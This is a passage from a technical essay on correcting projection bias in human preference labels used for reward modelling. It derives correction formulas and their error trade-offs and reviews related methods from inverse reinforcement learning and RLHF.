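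The final test should therefore compare the corrected model, an uncorrected one and one trained without the forecasts. If the corrected model doesn't beat the third, the forecasts aren't worth using. In a large group of users who all resembled the invented one, those in a rush would choose the detailed reply 27% of the time, but the uncorrected model would predict 55%. Its average penalty would be 0.74, worse than the 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. A correct adjustment would lower the penalty to 0.58, and about 85 independent judgments would usually be enough to detect the improvement.

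### When the assumed α is wrong

Now suppose that the user's true α is 0.2. Asked at leisure about a rush, they report 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4. A developer who assumes an α of 0.4 "corrects" this to

(−0.4 − 0.4 × 2) / 0.6 = −2.0.

The true value is −1, so the correction increased the error from 0.6 to 1.0. The table shows the estimated taste for other combinations, where the true value is also −1.

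| True α | No correction | Assuming α = 0.2 | Assuming α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1.75 | −3 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the developer assumes a value a, the remaining error is

(α − a) / (1 − a) × (taste in the elicitation state − taste in the use state).

Without a correction, the error is α times the same difference. Assuming too small an α therefore always improves the reward, but assuming too large an α can make it worse. An assumed α of 0.4 helps only if the true value is above 0.25, and an assumed α of 0.2 helps if the true value is above about 0.11. This is a reason to assume a value below the best guess. If a developer's best guess is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the value that minimizes the average squared error is about 0.33.

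The final test can detect an over-correction, but only with a lot of data. When the true α is 0.2, the average penalty on later judgments is 0.62 without a correction and 0.66 with the excessive correction. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,000 independent judgments.

Dividing by 1 − α also multiplies the sampling variance by 1 / (1 − α)², which is about 2.8 when α is 0.4 and 11 when α is 0.7. When α is 0.4, even a developer who knew α and the leisured taste exactly would need 2.8 times as many forecasts to estimate the corrected taste as precisely as the reported one. For the invented user, one judgment made during a rush is as informative as about 2.2 corrected forecasts. The developer may need still more forecasts if raters' states are correlated, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out reduces the effective number of observations. A deadline that puts a whole team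 of annotators in a hurry would correlate their states.

Using a single α for everyone causes a further problem if the reward is personal. Suppose again that half of the users have an α of 0 and half have an α of 0.8, with the same tastes as the invented user. Their pooled forecasts imply an α of 0.38, and correcting the pooled forecast with that value gives the correct reward of −1. But applying it to each person changes the forecast from −1 to −2.8 for users with an α of 0, and from +1.4 to +1.0 for the others. The correction therefore introduces an error for the first group, while the second group still gets the wrong reply. A developer who wants personal rewards needs either an α for each person or a much milder correction.

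### What published methods correct

Several methods already try to learn tastes from imperfect choices, and one explicitly addresses projection bias. In *Probe*, Li and Zhao (2023) study shoppers on Steam, an online store for video games. A shopper who wants one game sees a discounted bundle that includes it and must guess whether they will want the other games later. In the model, the shopper treats the true probability of wanting them, p, as if it were p raised to some power. An exponent of 0.5 turns a 25% chance into 50%, while an exponent of 2 turns it into about 6%. A second exponent distorts the chance of not wanting the games. Li and Zhao estimate both exponents for each shopper and each game from about 197,000 purchases.

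Li and Zhao's model predicted bundle purchases with an F1 score of 0.709. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that actually happened with the share of actual purchases that the model predicted. Fixing the exponents at 1, which means no bias, lowered the score to 0.569. Li and Zhao conclude that shoppers do have projection bias and that it varies from person to person.

I don't think the comparison shows this. Giving every shopper the same bias, in either direction, scored 0.570, almost the same as no bias. The gain therefore came from letting the exponents differ between shoppers and games, and a personal exponent could equally reflect a fondness for bundles. Li and Zhao also had no independent measure of whether shoppers would want the extra games. They approximated it by dividing the number of bundle purchases by the number of purchases of the main game alone. The data on playing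 time could have shown whether buyers played the extra games, but Li and Zhao used them to guess which game a bundle buyer had originally wanted.

They rejected the linear formula of Loewenstein and colleagues because it requires data on people's true future preferences, which a shop may not have. An AI developer can collect this data by asking people again after use.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid choosing a formula. They simulated agents that moved around a small grid to reach rewarding squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the agents' moves from the rewards, then used it to infer the rewards from the moves in new grids.

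In one version, the network first trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards. Acting on the rewards it then inferred earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. The average was 79.7% with rewards inferred on the assumption that agents made only random mistakes, and 67.0% on the assumption that they made none.

The network planned only approximately, though, and this reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. For agents with no bias, an exact planner earned 98% and the learned versions about 87%. The exact planner also did better on biased agents that made no random mistakes, even though it wrongly assumed they had no bias. Its score fell as low as 9% when agents did make random mistakes. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

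The corrected objective is one such middle ground, because it assumes the form of the bias and learns its size. Approximation also shouldn't hurt it much, since a pairwise forecast requires blending two rewards rather than planning a route. Judgments made after use would serve as the known rewards. Like Shah and colleagues' method, it would assume that people have the same bias across tasks, which they call a very strong assumption.

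#### Lowering the rationality of suspect labels

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each label its own rationality parameter instead of one for the whole dataset. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the label's parameter becomes

β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D)),

where θ sets how suspicious a label must be before it loses influence and k sets how sharply that happens. The researchers tested this on questions that have right answers, such as logic puzzles that tempt people into a known fallacy. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, a language model trained with the adjusted labels answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and less than 2% after training with a fixed β.

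That is a large gain, but it depends on how accurately the judge model recognizes each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognized with over 85% accuracy, the score rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the score rose by at most 1 point.

Projection bias would be a hard case for such a judge. Choosing a detailed summary for Monday isn't a recognizable fallacy, and the judge can't tell from the text that the user had free time on Sunday. Even if it identified every affected forecast and set β to 0.5, a reward model trained only on those forecasts would turn the reported +0.2 into +0.4, which is further from −1.

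The adjustment helps if the dataset also contains good labels. If half of the labels are these forecasts and half are judgments made on the spot during a rush, an ordinary reward model fits a gap of −0.37. Setting β to 0.5 for the forecasts moves the gap to −0.68, and setting β near 0 moves the gap to −1. But when β is near 0, the forecasts have almost no effect on the fit, so at best this method does as well as deleting them.

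The limitation applies to rationality parameters in general. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated several biases and found that estimating the parameter was useful, but that a tuned parameter couldn't always represent systematically biased behavior.

#### Weighting recent labels more

Son and colleagues address preference drift by multiplying the penalty for a label from time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a label counts about half as much as one collected 14 steps later. They simulated drift by labelling the data with one reward model up to a certain date and another after it. When the switch came late and changed most of the labels, their method predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary direct preference optimization. The two methods did equally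 well when there was no drift.

This changes how much each label counts, but not what the model infers from it. A forecast that the invented user made at leisure yesterday gets nearly full weight, though it is as wrong about Monday's rush as one made last year. The weighting could even make the problem worse. With γ at 0.95 and one step per day, most of the weight falls on the last few weeks, so if work was quiet then, forecasts made at leisure would dominate.

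Recency weighting should help with states that change slowly. A programmer's skill last month was closer to its present level than their skill last year, so projection bias should distort last month's forecast less. A developer could therefore use both methods, with recency weights for lasting changes and the corrected objective for temporary ones.

| Method | What it corrects | What it does with a leisured forecast about a rush |
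|---|---|---|
| Corrected objective | Projection between recorded states | Recovers the rushed taste if α is right |
| Li and Zhao | Misjudged chances of wanting a product later | Nothing, because it has no measure of state |
| Shah and colleagues | Any bias that stays the same across similar tasks | Could learn to correct it from examples with known rewards |
| *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* | Labels that a judge model recognizes as biased | At best, ignores it |
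| Son and colleagues | Outdated labels | Keeps it if it is recent |

### Can choices reveal both tastes and errors?

A more basic objection to all such corrections is that behavior alone can't separate a person's reward function from their "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, mistakes included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior.

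Even knowing what a person would do in every situation isn't enough to infer their preferences. Their choices are compatible with perfect rationality and a reward for doing exactly what they did, with perfect anti-rationality and the opposite reward, or with having no preferences at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't favor the sensible explanation over such alternatives, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. A sensible one has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, so they argue that it is probably longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation adds almost nothing to its length.

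The invented user's on-the-spot choices, for example, suggest tastes of +2 and −1, and their forecasts suggest an α of 0.4. But the user would make all the same choices if their real tastes were −2 and +1 and they always leaned towards the reply they liked less. The final test wouldn't detect this, because judgments made after use are choices too. More plausibly, the user could be deliberately compromising between their present and later wishes in their forecasts.

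Estimating α from matched and mismatched states therefore requires two assumptions. The first is that the projection formula describes how people forecast. The data can provide evidence against this, for instance if the two directions of forecast imply very different values of α. The second is that what people choose in the use state shows what is good for them on that occasion. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, and no amount of choice data can establish it.

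People constantly judge what others want and where others are being irrational, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope, despite their result, that a few such assumptions and enough data would settle the rest.

The grid experiments support this hope to some extent. Shah and colleagues tried inferring the bias and the rewards together, with no known rewards. When the network started from random settings, acting on the inferred rewards earned between −4% and 3% of the maximum. When the network started out imitating a perfect planner, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational, acting on them earned about 85%. A fairly weak assumption was therefore enough to get most of the reward, although the agents were simulated and most of them were close to rational.

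Leaving the reward uncorrected doesn't avoid the problem, because standard training on forecasts also assumes a planner. It assumes that people foresee their tastes perfectly apart from random error, which is the corrected objective with α set to 0. The objection gives no reason to prefer 0 to 0.4, and the snack experiment is some evidence against 0.

Asking people directly also helps. A developer could show the user their forecast and their later choice, and ask which one the assistant should follow. The developer still has to interpret the answer, as with any other behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values shift with things as trivial as question order. But I think a user's considered answer is good enough to act on for a preference about reply length. It is less conclusive in cases like Bob's, where the system has changed the person answering.

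### How much a wrong model of people matters

No model of human choice will be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from how someone acts. Better psychology can reduce the mismatch between the model and the person, but the practical question is whether a small remaining mismatch produces a small error in the reward.

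Hong and Bhatia are fairly optimistic. Their worst case requires a person whose behavior departs from the model on exactly the actions in the dataset. They exclude such cases by assuming that behavior is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Under this assumption,

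expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × (distance between the real and assumed behavior),

where the distance is the KL divergence and c measures how sharply the data favor one reward over another.

The researchers also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate them and treated it as the true human behavior. As the researchers moved their assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred landing site shrank, and they found no sign that a slightly wrong model led to a very large error.

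Other theoretical work is less reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a person's behavior can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to the size of the error and concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. These results don't contradict Hong and Bhatia's bound, which holds only under its log-concavity assumption, but they mean that a developer can't take that assumption for granted.

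The risk in using the corrected objective depends on what is wrong. If only α is wrong, the error formula above applies, and the error stays modest at moderate values of α. For the invented user, each 0.1 of error in α shifts the corrected taste by 0.5 when the assumed α is 0.4, and by 1.5 when it is 0.8. Hong and Bhatia's bound behaves similarly. For a single reward gap within a limited range, the correction multiplies c by (1 − α)², which makes the bound about 2.8 times looser at an α of 0.4.

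Other mistakes don't shrink as the estimate of α improves. If the user's +0.2 was a deliberate request for detail, the correction still turns it into −1. If salience caused the error, the formula has the wrong functional form. In a large neural network, the reward isn't a single gap, so the log-concavity assumption may not hold.

Before correcting real labels, a developer can explore these risks by simulating users with known tastes, generating their forecasts under several competing models of how people choose, and applying the same correction to all of them. The simulations should include people with no bias, people with very different values of α, and people who are setting rules. If the correction often makes the reward worse for some of these groups, the developer should assume a smaller α or leave out the forecasts and rely on judgments made at the moment of use.
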